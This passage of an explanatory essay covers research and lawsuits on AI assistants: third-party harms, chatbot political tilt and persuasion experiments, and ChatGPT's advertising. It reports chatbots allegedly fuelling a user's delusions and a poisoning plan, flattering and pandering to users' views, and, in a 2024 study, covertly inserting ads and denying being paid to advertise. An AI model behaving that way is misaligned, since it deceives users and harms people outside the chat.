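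Nobody outside the company can draw such a sample. Researchers can ask volunteers to donate their chats, but a man who is ashamed of how he treated his wife is unlikely to donate the conversation in which he asked for advice about it. If he did, the researchers would receive an account of his wife that she never agreed to share. Privacy protects the absent person as well as the user, which makes it harder to argue that companies should simply open their archives.

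Outsiders can still test the models, as Cheng and colleagues did by sending the same prompts to all 11. Such tests show how a model responds to a typical quarrel, but not how often users bring it real ones, how a conversation develops over 50 exchanges, or what the user does afterwards.

Anthropic could analyse the 1.5 million conversations because its tool Clio uses language models to classify and summarise chats, so researchers don't have to read them. Sharma and colleagues published their prompts and classification rules so that others could repeat the analysis, but only another AI company would have comparable chats. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing results that reflect badly on its own product. Other developers can choose not to investigate, or can investigate and publish nothing, and the public couldn't tell which they had done.

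Even Anthropic has only a partial view. Privacy rules kept Sharma and colleagues from following a user from one conversation to the next. Anthropic also keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so to study change over time, the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps for longer. In those, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, whether more vulnerable people had started giving ratings, or whether users had become more willing to confide in Claude.

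The larger gap is that the company hears only from the user. If a sister stops speaking to her brother after he sends her a message Claude wrote, her reaction enters the data only if he later mentions it to Claude.

### Lawsuits over people whom users killed or hurt

When a private conversation precedes a violent crime, the victims or their families can sue. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself that August. The suit alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports that the complaint calls the case the first against an AI company over harm to a third party.

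Soelberg's own estate has filed a separate suit in federal court. A judge refused to dismiss it in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI had argued that the family was improperly suing in two courts at once, so the ruling did not address whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

Another suit is closer to the ordinary quarrels in the studies. James Gates, of North Carolina, alleges that his wife consulted ChatGPT about their marital problems and that it drew up a plan for her to poison him. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* says he also alleges that, before that, the chatbot encouraged her delusion that he was abusive. These claims are unproven. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* notes that prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder in 2025 but dropped the case in April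 2026 for lack of evidence.

The largest group of cases follows the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people. By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 suits from survivors, victims' relatives, the provincial government and the local school district, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The suits focus more on OpenAI's silence than on ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI closed the attacker's account in June 2025 over conversations about violence but did not tell the police. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a report.

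OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits. It argues that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech, that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and that the company has no duty to protect third parties like the one California law places on psychotherapists. It has also asked a Florida court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

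These cases are weak evidence of how often assistants contribute to violence, because they are few and extreme, and it is hard to establish what a disturbed or violent person would have done without a chatbot. But they give outsiders a way to see private chats. OpenAI wanted to keep the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat records under seal, and the province and school district objected that this would hide more than 29,000 messages. In December 2026 the judge rejected most of OpenAI's request, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. She allowed the company to withhold instructions for making weapons and some names, and scheduled the court documents for release on 8 December, ten months after the shooting.

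## Political conversations with chatbots

People also ask assistants about immigration, wars and elections. A slanted answer rarely hurts one person the way bad advice about a quarrel can. But the same few models answer millions of people, many of whom vote, so a slant could influence the result of a vote, which also binds people who have never used an assistant.

### The case that assistants reverse the precedent

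The philosopher Dan Williams argued in an essay of 3 March 2026 that AI assistants shift influence back to experts. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits him with the word "technocratising" for this effect. According to Hvylya's summary, Williams thinks social media helped populists less through viral fake news than by exposing voters to widespread non-elite views and making it easier to mobilise around them. A private chat with an assistant does not expose voters to those views or make it easier to mobilise around them.

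Williams borrows the writer Dylan Matthews's idea that language models are "epistemically converging", meaning that they bring people's pictures of reality closer together, while social media pulled them apart (reported in Hvylya). He also thinks chatbots can succeed where human experts often fail, because experts who try to educate the public can seem condescending and rude, whereas language models deliver the same opinions "without such status threats" (quoted in From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?*, 2026).

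He accepts that sycophancy and personalisation will bias the answers, but he claims the answers will still be more reliable than most of what people would otherwise read or watch. Showing only that assistants flatter their users therefore doesn't refute him.

John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tried to measure the effect later that month. He took the public's views from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American adults. According to James Rosen-Birch's critique in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch then had language models play members of the public and discuss political subjects with the mainstream chatbots. He told half of these simulated users what to believe, based on survey data, and gave the other half no instructions.

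Burn-Murdoch reported that every chatbot nudged users away from the most extreme positions. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, steered conversations towards the centre-right, while ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. A nudge towards the centre-left moves most people slightly left but moves people on the far left towards the centre.

To estimate where each user would end up, he averaged the user's opinion with the chatbot's response:

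new opinion = 0.8 × user's initial opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

In the invented example below, opinions run from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). One chatbot gives everyone an answer at 55. The other flatters users by giving each an answer halfway between 55 and their own opinion.

| User's initial opinion | After the chatbot that always answers 55 | After the chatbot that goes halfway to the user |
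| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 50 | 51 | 50.5 |
| 95 | 87 | 91 |

Both chatbots moderate users with extreme opinions, and flattery only halves the effect. Under the formula, any chatbot whose answers are less extreme than a user's opinion pulls that user toward the center. Burn-Murdoch measured the chatbots' answers but assumed how people react to them.

Rosen-Birch objects to that assumption. Burn-Murdoch justified the 20% weight by citing a persuasion study in *Science* with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models. The study instructed its chatbots to persuade, and Rosen-Birch argues that its results don't support a uniform 20% shift towards whatever an ordinary chatbot favours. He adds that one language model persuading another is poor evidence about people, since models tend to be agreeable.

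The scale is also open to question. From Arse to Elbow reports a discussion of the data with Burn-Murdoch and concludes that the survey questions were designed to accentuate differences between Democrats and Republicans, so the "far left" position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, a nudge away from that end of the scale has little to do with extremism.

The blog also points out that expert views aren't always moderate. On whether vaccines cause autism, experts are at one end of the scale, and an answer in the middle would be wrong. Burn-Murdoch's best evidence for Williams's view is on questions like this one. He found that chatbots almost never agreed with conspiratorial claims about vaccines or rigged elections, while people who post on social media hold such beliefs more often than the general public does. This result doesn't depend on the 80/20 formula. As the blog says, a model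 that repeats expert opinion will also repeat the experts' mistakes, but good newspapers have the same limitation.

### Chatbots built to reduce polarization

Experiments with real people avoid the problem of simulated users. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue and wrote down their position on it. Each participant then discussed the issue with a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot a party (the participant's own or the other one) and a stance (agreeing or disagreeing with the participant).

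The researchers expected polarization to fall most when the chatbot's opinion was unusual for its party, for example when a "Republican" chatbot agreed with a Democrat on tariffs. The table compares three of the chatbots with the one that belonged to the participant's own party and agreed with them. The warmth gap is how much warmer participants felt towards their own party than towards the other, and it averaged 47.5 points before the conversations.

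| Chatbot | Warmth gap | Satisfaction with the discussion | Willingness to discuss politics with that group again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other party, agreed | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

The largest effect came from the chatbot that represented the other party but agreed with participants, mostly because they felt 4.27 points warmer towards that party. They also thought that party's supporters were closer to them on the issue. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, the gap between their feelings towards the two parties narrowed mainly because they felt colder towards their own, which is a less attractive way to reduce polarization. The effect of a chatbot from the other party that disagreed with them is doubtful, since it disappeared when the researchers counted only participants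 who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

None of the chatbots changed participants' own positions on the issue. When the researchers surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, nearly all the differences had disappeared.

Participants were most satisfied with the chatbot from their own party that agreed with them, but it left the warmth gap widest. A company that chose among the four designs by user satisfaction would therefore choose the worst one for relations between the parties. The design that narrowed the gap most ranked second on satisfaction, so the conflict between satisfying users and improving those relations is milder than it could have been. But that chatbot works by claiming a party allegiance, which an ordinary assistant doesn't have.

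Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tried to change opinions themselves. In December 2024 he asked 811 Americans how far the next US administration should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level, and he excluded anyone who initially chose it. Participants then chatted for up to six minutes with one of two versions of GPT-4o. He instructed one to persuade them to choose 4 and gave it fact-checked arguments to use. He told the other to make them feel validated and more confident in their existing opinion.

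The persuading chatbot moved people 0.39 of a scale point closer to the middle than the validating one did, a difference Walter describes as about 20 percentage points less polarization. The gap between the average liberal and the average conservative shrank from 1.86 points to 1.58. Most participants in both groups didn't change their answer. The effect was still statistically significant about a month later, in a survey Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

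The validating chatbot in his comparison group is close to what critics fear from a sycophantic assistant, but it did not widen the gap between liberals and conservatives. Six minutes is a short time, though, and people who hear for months that they are right may react differently. Participants also enjoyed and trusted the validating chatbot more, even though they learned less from it. As in the experiments on personal advice, users gave higher ratings to the version that did not change their views.

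In August 2025 Walter ran a second trial, on immigration, with 838 participants. Some talked to a chatbot, some talked to another participant who would earn $1 for persuading them, and some only read a list of arguments, which the chatbot and the human persuaders also had. All three groups moved roughly 10 percentage points towards the middle, with no significant differences between them, although the change among those who talked to a human was not statistically significant by itself. People enjoyed the chatbot most, and it was the only treatment that made them more likely to think that their opponents shared their moral values.

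Kim and colleagues measured hostility. Walter aimed for the middle of a scale because people who agree that polarization is bad stop agreeing once someone says which position is right. Neither tested Williams's claim directly. A direct test would measure whether people who regularly ask an assistant about politics end up with more accurate beliefs than people who get their information elsewhere.

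The more common objection is that researchers built these chatbots to challenge users or upset their expectations, and nobody instructs an ordinary assistant to do that. A defender can reply that the chatbots in Burn-Murdoch's test were ordinary ones and still gave moderate answers. This reply has some force, because it shows that a chatbot doesn't need special instructions to disagree with a user who holds extreme views.

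But ordinary chatbots also adapt to the person they are talking to. *AI Pandering* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT and Grok that has not been peer-reviewed, used language models to play users with different politics who never stated their ideology outright. In multi-turn conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, it found consistent evidence that both chatbots tailored their responses to the politics they had inferred. The two findings are compatible if chatbots move part of the way towards each user's views, like the second chatbot in the invented example. In that case assistants would still bring people's views together, but less than Burn-Murdoch's headline suggests. Both tests used simulated users, so neither establishes how real people's opinions change.

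### Chatbots told to win an argument

The instructions in these trials favoured moderation, but the same technique works for other goals. In experiments around elections in several countries, chatbots shifted voters' preferences between candidates. Researchers have also used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories and, in other experiments, into them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive current models are. The team, which includes researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran its experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner trying to persuade them, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the partner was a human or one of several leading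 models.

The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard, since the best in most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics, and how much further the AI moved them.

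| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results, even though it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

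Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims persuaded more.

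This seems to conflict with Walter's second trial, in which the chatbot did no better than humans and each extra argument it made was associated with slightly less movement towards the middle. The most likely reason is that Walter gave his chatbot, his human persuaders and his readers the same short list of arguments, which removed most of the advantage of knowing more. He also used an older model.

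False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and were just as strongly associated with participants' sense that they had learned a lot. Participants were hardly more likely to think their conversation partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A developer that relied on users' ratings to catch political falsehoods would therefore miss nearly all of them. Some models in the study were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so accuracy depends heavily on what developers do.

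The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect of 1.9 points is still notable after one conversation of about 15 minutes. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the effect.

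Such conversations may be rare outside experiments, since people are not normally paid to spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot. In a large survey cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute, 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI being used to manipulate public opinion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that such fears are likely to be exaggerated, because most people will still consume little political news and lasting changes of opinion at scale will remain difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues partly agree, noting that messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so reach can matter more. A campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot, which is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot will transform an election. The need for reach is less reassuring about general-purpose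 assistants, because people already use them every day for other reasons.

### A tilt that reaches every user

A person who asks friends about politics also gets slanted answers, but different people's friends lean in different directions. One model's answers can lean the same way for all its users, and this shared bias does not average out.

Suppose that a conversation moves user *i*'s opinion by *b* + *e*ᵢ points away from where accurate information would have left it. The tilt *b* is the same for everyone. The error *e*ᵢ differs from user to user, is zero on average, has a typical size (standard deviation) of σ and is independent of other users' errors. The average over *N* users is

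*b* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *N*

Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of only σ√*N*. Dividing by *N* gives a typical average error of σ/√*N*, which shrinks as users are added, while *b* stays the same. The table uses invented values of 10 points for σ and 1 point for *b*.

| Number of users | Typical size of the averaged errors (points) | Common tilt (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
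| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 million | 0.003 | 1 |

The tilt is a tenth the size of the ordinary error for any single user, so nobody would notice it, but across 10 million users the errors nearly cancel out, leaving only the tilt.

Suppose these 10 million people vote in a referendum. Their opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, everyone above 50 votes yes, and the result would otherwise be a tie. A one-point tilt towards yes would move everyone between 49 and 50 above 50. That is 1% of the users, or 100,000 people, so yes would win by 200,000 votes. If the effect faded to about a seventh, as it did in the persuasion experiments, some 14,000 people would still change sides and yes would win by about 28,000. On Burn-Murdoch's assumption that users move a fifth of the way towards the chatbot, an answer five points off would produce the original one-point tilt.

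The example probably overstates the tilt's effect, because real votes are seldom tied and many users never ask about politics. Competing assistants can also offset each other. If 80% of users had an assistant that moved them one point to the left and 20% had one that moved them one point to the right, the net tilt would be 0.6 points to the left. But competition helps only when assistants tilt in different directions, and in Burn-Murdoch's test three of the four named chatbots leaned the same way.

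A common tilt is not new. Switching on X's ranking algorithm moved users' political views to the right, and newspapers and broadcasters have always had house opinions. But readers usually know a newspaper's opinions and can discount them. From Arse to Elbow argues that the tilts Burn-Murdoch found match the preferences of each chatbot's owner, with Grok more conservative and the others more liberal. The match doesn't show that the owners intended the tilts, since training text can also give a model a tilt that nobody chose.

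If an assistant flatters its users, it can move left-wing users further left and right-wing users further right by the same amount. The average opinion then doesn't change, but the two sides end up further apart, so an assistant with a low average tilt can still do harm. An assistant can also lean the same way with everyone on some topics and follow each user's views on others.

Outsiders can study a political tilt shared across users more easily than the private advice in the previous section, because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times. Chara Podimata, one of the MIT researchers who studied 16 million chatbot responses about elections, told Fortune (2025) that such work should accompany every US election. She wants it to cover how models adjust their answers to different users, which a test with a single neutral question would miss. Measuring the tilt also requires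 agreement on where the political centre is. Brookings, which gave chatbots political quizzes designed for people, warns that the quizzes oversimplify complex views and that its tests could not fully capture how chatbots behave in long conversations.

Even a reliable measurement of a chatbot's political tilt would not settle who decides what the tilt should be. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap, persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. But if every campaign uses the same few models, the companies that supply them gain influence over all sides by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for, even if all users have equal access.

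Private chats don't go viral, so a stranger can't spread an inflammatory post through a million ChatGPT conversations. That closes off one route to mass influence, but the developer can still alter the answers everyone gets by changing how it trains or instructs the model. Such a change could bring the public closer to expert opinion, as Williams hopes, or closer to the owner's opinion, and users' ratings would be a poor guide to which was happening.

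## Advertising in ChatGPT

A developer that can change the answers everyone gets could also change them for money. Social media companies depend on advertisers. An assistant's developer may depend on them less if its users pay directly, but only about one in twelve ChatGPT users does. In December 2026, OpenAI said that more than 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, out of more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026).

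The share of ChatGPT users who pay has probably risen. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites estimates of about 5% for early 2025. But *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the new total of over 100 million includes business plans, which OpenAI left out of the 50 million it reported in February, and that the company has not published the split. Subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, pay $8 a month and still see ads.

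### How the ads arrived

In May 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of ads in AI answers "uniquely unsettling" and advertising a "last resort", according to Storyboard18. On 16 January 2026 the company announced that it would test ads and published five principles for them in Fidji Simo's post *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026).

The test began on 9 February with logged-in adults in the United States on the free and Go plans. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March and had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that the company added 26 countries in October, for a total of 89, and said that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI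 also announced a US test of picture ads beside the images ChatGPT generates, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026).

By August the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a Fortune report that OpenAI was on course for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026. The ads have grown fast for a new product, but they are a small part of OpenAI's business. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, puts total revenue at $10 billion a quarter.

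### The rules for ads

Under OpenAI's rules, every ad is labeled and appears separately from the answer. The company says ads do not influence what ChatGPT writes. The software picks an ad by matching advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past reactions to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Advertisers learn how many people saw or clicked an ad, but can't read the chats.

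Users can turn off ad personalisation, delete the data used for ads, or move to a plan without ads. When the test began, free users could also refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. Only the user has these controls, but past chats also contain many facts about other people. A user's sister, for example, cannot control whether mentions of her pregnancy or divorce are used to personalise ads.

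OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics "like health, mental health or politics". The rule on politics stops a campaign from buying an ad beside a question about immigration, provided the software recognises the question as political. This removes one way that paid messages could have reached the political conversations described in the previous section.

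The topic rules restrict where an ad appears more than who may advertise. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools* reports that OpenAI named WeightWatchers among the brands that had found customers more cheaply through ChatGPT. A weight-loss company can presumably advertise next to a recipe without breaking the rule on health. The examples of excluded topics do not include quarrels with relatives, though in October OpenAI described controls meant to keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. Outsiders cannot check how well the software classifies conversations.

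### How OpenAI judged the pilot

On 26 March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", low ad dismissal rates and steady improvement in ad relevance. It said these signals supported moving to the next phase, but gave no figures.

Trust scores and dismissal rates are reasonable evidence of whether users mind the ads, which was a real worry. But both reflect only users' reactions, so they couldn't have measured a loss to anyone else. For example, if an ad wins customers by exaggerating what a product does, an honest competitor loses sales.

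A low dismissal rate could also mean either that users like the ads or that they overlook them, because people close only the ads they notice and don't want. The experiment described below gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously.

### What each way of charging rewards

Suppose a user sends *q* messages a month and each costs the company *c* to answer. The company can charge a flat monthly fee *p*, earn an average of *a* in advertising per message, or charge a metered price *m* per message. Its monthly profit from that user is:

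- flat fee: *p* − *cq*
- advertising: (*a* − *c*)*q*
- metering: (*m* − *c*)*q*

The table uses the $20 price of ChatGPT's Plus plan as the fee. The cost of 1 cent per message, the metered price of 3 cents, and the rate of one ad per four messages are invented. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* reports a price of about $60 per thousand views for the first ads, or 6 cents a view. At one ad per four messages, *a* is 1.5 cents per message.

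| Messages a month | Flat fee | Advertising | Metering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | $17.00 | $1.50 | $6.00 |
| 900 | $11.00 | $4.50 | $18.00 |
| 2,400 | −$4.00 | $12.00 | $48.00 |

A company that charges a flat fee has no direct reason to keep people talking, so the hope placed in subscriptions is sound in this respect. Each extra message costs the company a cent and brings in no revenue, whereas it would earn money under the other two arrangements.

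The company does have a strong reason to keep users subscribed. If a user renews each month with probability *s*, the subscription lasts 1/(1 − *s*) months on average, so the total profit is (*p* − *cq*)/(1 − *s*). At 300 messages a month and a 90% chance of renewal, that comes to $170. Halving the number of messages would add only $15, while raising the chance of renewal to 95% would double the total. The company may even want heavier use if it forms a habit. If the user sent 600 messages a month instead of 300, monthly profit would drop to $14, but total profit would still rise if the chance of renewal went from 90% to 92%. An assistant that flatters people into coming back can therefore be profitable under a flat fee as well.

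Advertising gives the company a reason to encourage more use only while *a* is larger than *c*. In the example, that requires an ad on more than one message in six. If one in ten carried an ad, the company would lose 0.4 cents per message and would do better to ration free use. That incentive can reverse without any change of policy if answers become cheaper to produce or advertisers pay more.

OpenAI's actual ad income is still far below the example's. A rate of $1 billion a year, spread over roughly 1.1 billion people who don't pay, is about 8 cents per person per month. That average is misleadingly low because many of those people lived where ChatGPT had no ads in August 2026, but it suggests that most free messages still cost more than they earned from ads. OpenAI therefore has good reason to show more ads, find more valuable ones, or both. In August, the Chinese technology writer 数码速览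 (2026) reported in *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* that OpenAI had lifted the limit on text messages for free users. OpenAI might have done this because it expects *a* to overtake *c*, but a cheaper model or pressure from competitors would explain it equally well.

OpenAI states as a principle that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. But people see more ads when they send more messages and return more often, so the company could keep to this principle and still increase its ad income by encouraging both.

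Charging for each message limits use in a way that advertising doesn't. A user who pays 3 cents per message will stop when another one isn't worth 3 cents. OpenAI already sells metered access to businesses and software developers, and this pricing suits agents, which can take many steps on a single request. But metering discourages use only through the user's own bill.

None of the three formulas includes losses to third parties. Suppose one message in 1,000 leads a user to do something that costs somebody else $20, an average of 2 cents per message. Outsiders then lose $6 a month if the user sends 300 messages and $18 if the user sends 900, but the profits in the table don't change. Preventing these losses altogether wouldn't change the developer's profit either, unless the developer had been facing lawsuits like the ones over Tumbler Ridge.

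The business model still matters to outsiders because it affects *q*. Advertising and metering reward a company for increasing the number of messages, including the occasional harmful ones, while a flat subscription fee gives it some reason to limit that number. Subscriptions may therefore reduce how often the harm occurs, but they don't give the company a reason to notice it.

### Whether the rules will last

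Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models, and resigned the week the US test began. In a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted, she says she doesn't consider ads immoral and expects the first ones to follow the rules. She worries about later versions because she thinks the advertising business will give OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules".

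Hitzig offers Facebook as the precedent. In its early years, Facebook promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. It later abolished the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes presented as giving people more control had made private information public. She attributes this gradual retreat to an advertising model that rewarded engagement. She thinks there is more to exploit in ChatGPT, because people have told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, thinking it had no ulterior motive.

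One company's history can't establish what another will do, and OpenAI appears to have kept its central rules for the first ten months. Its October announcements still promised that ads would be labelled, kept separate from answers and shown only on the free and Go plans. The ad formats have become more ambitious, and OpenAI told advertisers in October that it was looking for "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. The January post had already described asking an ad questions before buying, so this doesn't break a promise. The January promises were also narrower than they might sound. OpenAI promised to keep one paid plan free of ads but, as *ChatGPT Shows Ads* notes, left open the possibility of ads on other paid plans.

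OpenAI defends ads as a way to give people who can't afford a subscription better models with fewer limits. Friar told the World Economic Forum in January that the company's mission was not "for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). This is a serious argument, because eleven in twelve users pay nothing, and an assistant funded only by subscriptions would have to exclude many of them or serve them at a loss.

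Hitzig accepts that access matters, and notes that the most expensive plans for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. She denies that the choice is between exclusion and manipulation, and proposes three alternatives:

- Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid employees for would also pay a surcharge that funds free access, much as American telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and poorer customers.
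- OpenAI could keep its ads but submit to a board with binding power over which conversations it may use for targeting. Independent experts and representatives of the people whose data is at stake would sit on it.
- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users would control their data, as the Swiss cooperative MIDATA does for its members' health records.

The surcharge changes the incentive most directly. If the fund paid a fixed amount for each free user, that amount would work like the flat fee *p*, and the company would have no reason to encourage extra messages. The board and the cooperative would leave (*a* − *c*)*q* in place and restrain the company from outside. They would also mainly represent users, so a competitor harmed by a misleading ad, or a user's brother hurt by flattering advice the user received, would need some other way to be heard.

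Anthropic chose not to run ads. *Claude is a space to think*, published on 4 February, gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one funded by ads would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers create an incentive to get people to use the product for longer and return more often, although the most useful conversation may be short. It adds that these incentives tend to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on advertising.

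The argument about returning users fits the formula, but Anthropic is not neutral. It published the pledge alongside a multimillion-dollar Super Bowl campaign attacking OpenAI's ads. It also needs ad money less, because it earns its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions, which brought in $17 billion in its latest quarter. The pledge is a company policy, and Anthropic says it would explain its reasons if it revisited it.

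Anthropic found Claude flattering users who asked about their relationships even though Claude had no ads, so avoiding ads isn't enough to prevent sycophancy. Advertising could still make sycophancy worse by making each return visit more valuable to the company.

### Ads woven into the answer

The worst case for users is an assistant that recommends whatever advertisers pay for. Tang, Sun and colleagues built such an assistant for *GenAI Advertising* (2024). Their software assigned each conversation a topic, inferred a profile of the user from the chat, and drew a product at random from ten candidates for that topic to imitate an advertising auction. It then instructed the model to work the product into its answer.

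The researchers recruited 179 people in the United States and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Each person used one of six versions, which paired either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 with no ads, unlabeled ads, or ads with a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of the answer. Participants spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then rated the chatbot before any question mentioned advertising.

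About half of the 58 participants who were shown labeled ads didn't notice the label, and at most four clicked on it. In the groups that got ads, between 67% and 88% noticed that products or brands were mentioned, but fewer recognized the mentions as advertising. Some thought the links were sources and found the chatbot more credible for including them. One participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

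People who used GPT-4o with ads rated it more helpful and credible than people who used it without ads. But adding ads to a smaller version of the model slightly lowered its scores on some standard tests, including from 64.6% to 62.2% on a test of general knowledge, and left others roughly unchanged. A company that chose between the two versions of GPT-4o by user ratings would have picked the one that followed advertisers' instructions.

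The evidence that the ads changed what people chose is weaker. Tang and Shin (2026) write in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, their account of the study for a general audience, that the chatbots "influenced people's choices about products", but the study did not measure purchases. Participants who got unlabelled ads from GPT-4o viewed the products about 19% more favourably than the other groups did, and 27 of the 119 people who got ads asked the chatbot about an advertised product. Only seven participants clicked on any link. Another 21 said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but that number includes people who saw no ads, and the examples are a meal plan and tips for baking bread. Each group had only about 30 people, so even the finding that ads made opinions more favourable needs to be confirmed in a larger trial.

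The first outsiders to lose were the sellers whose products the software didn't pick. It chose products at random, so in a real market a firm with a better product could lose a customer to one that had paid, and never know that the conversation took place. A social media feed can also sell attention to the highest bidder, but there the user sees the ad among other posts, whereas in the experiment the ad took the place of advice.

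Advertising could also reach outsiders through text written for a user. One participant asked for a teaching application and got a letter in which the applicant praised Canva, a design service, as part of her creative hobbies. An employer who received the letter would have read the advertisement as the applicant's own words. The "Sponsored" link was in the chat window, so the employer would not have seen it.

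### Separate ads and sponsored agents

The most important difference between these ads and OpenAI's is that OpenAI's appear outside the answer, and the company says that ChatGPT writes the answer without regard to them. If that holds, a user can copy a cover letter without copying an ad, and the answer can still include a rival's product on its merits. Tang and colleagues also put ads in every answer where the product was remotely relevant, and gave no special protection to sensitive topics. Their experiment shows that user ratings would give little warning if a company put ads inside its answers, which OpenAI has promised not to do.

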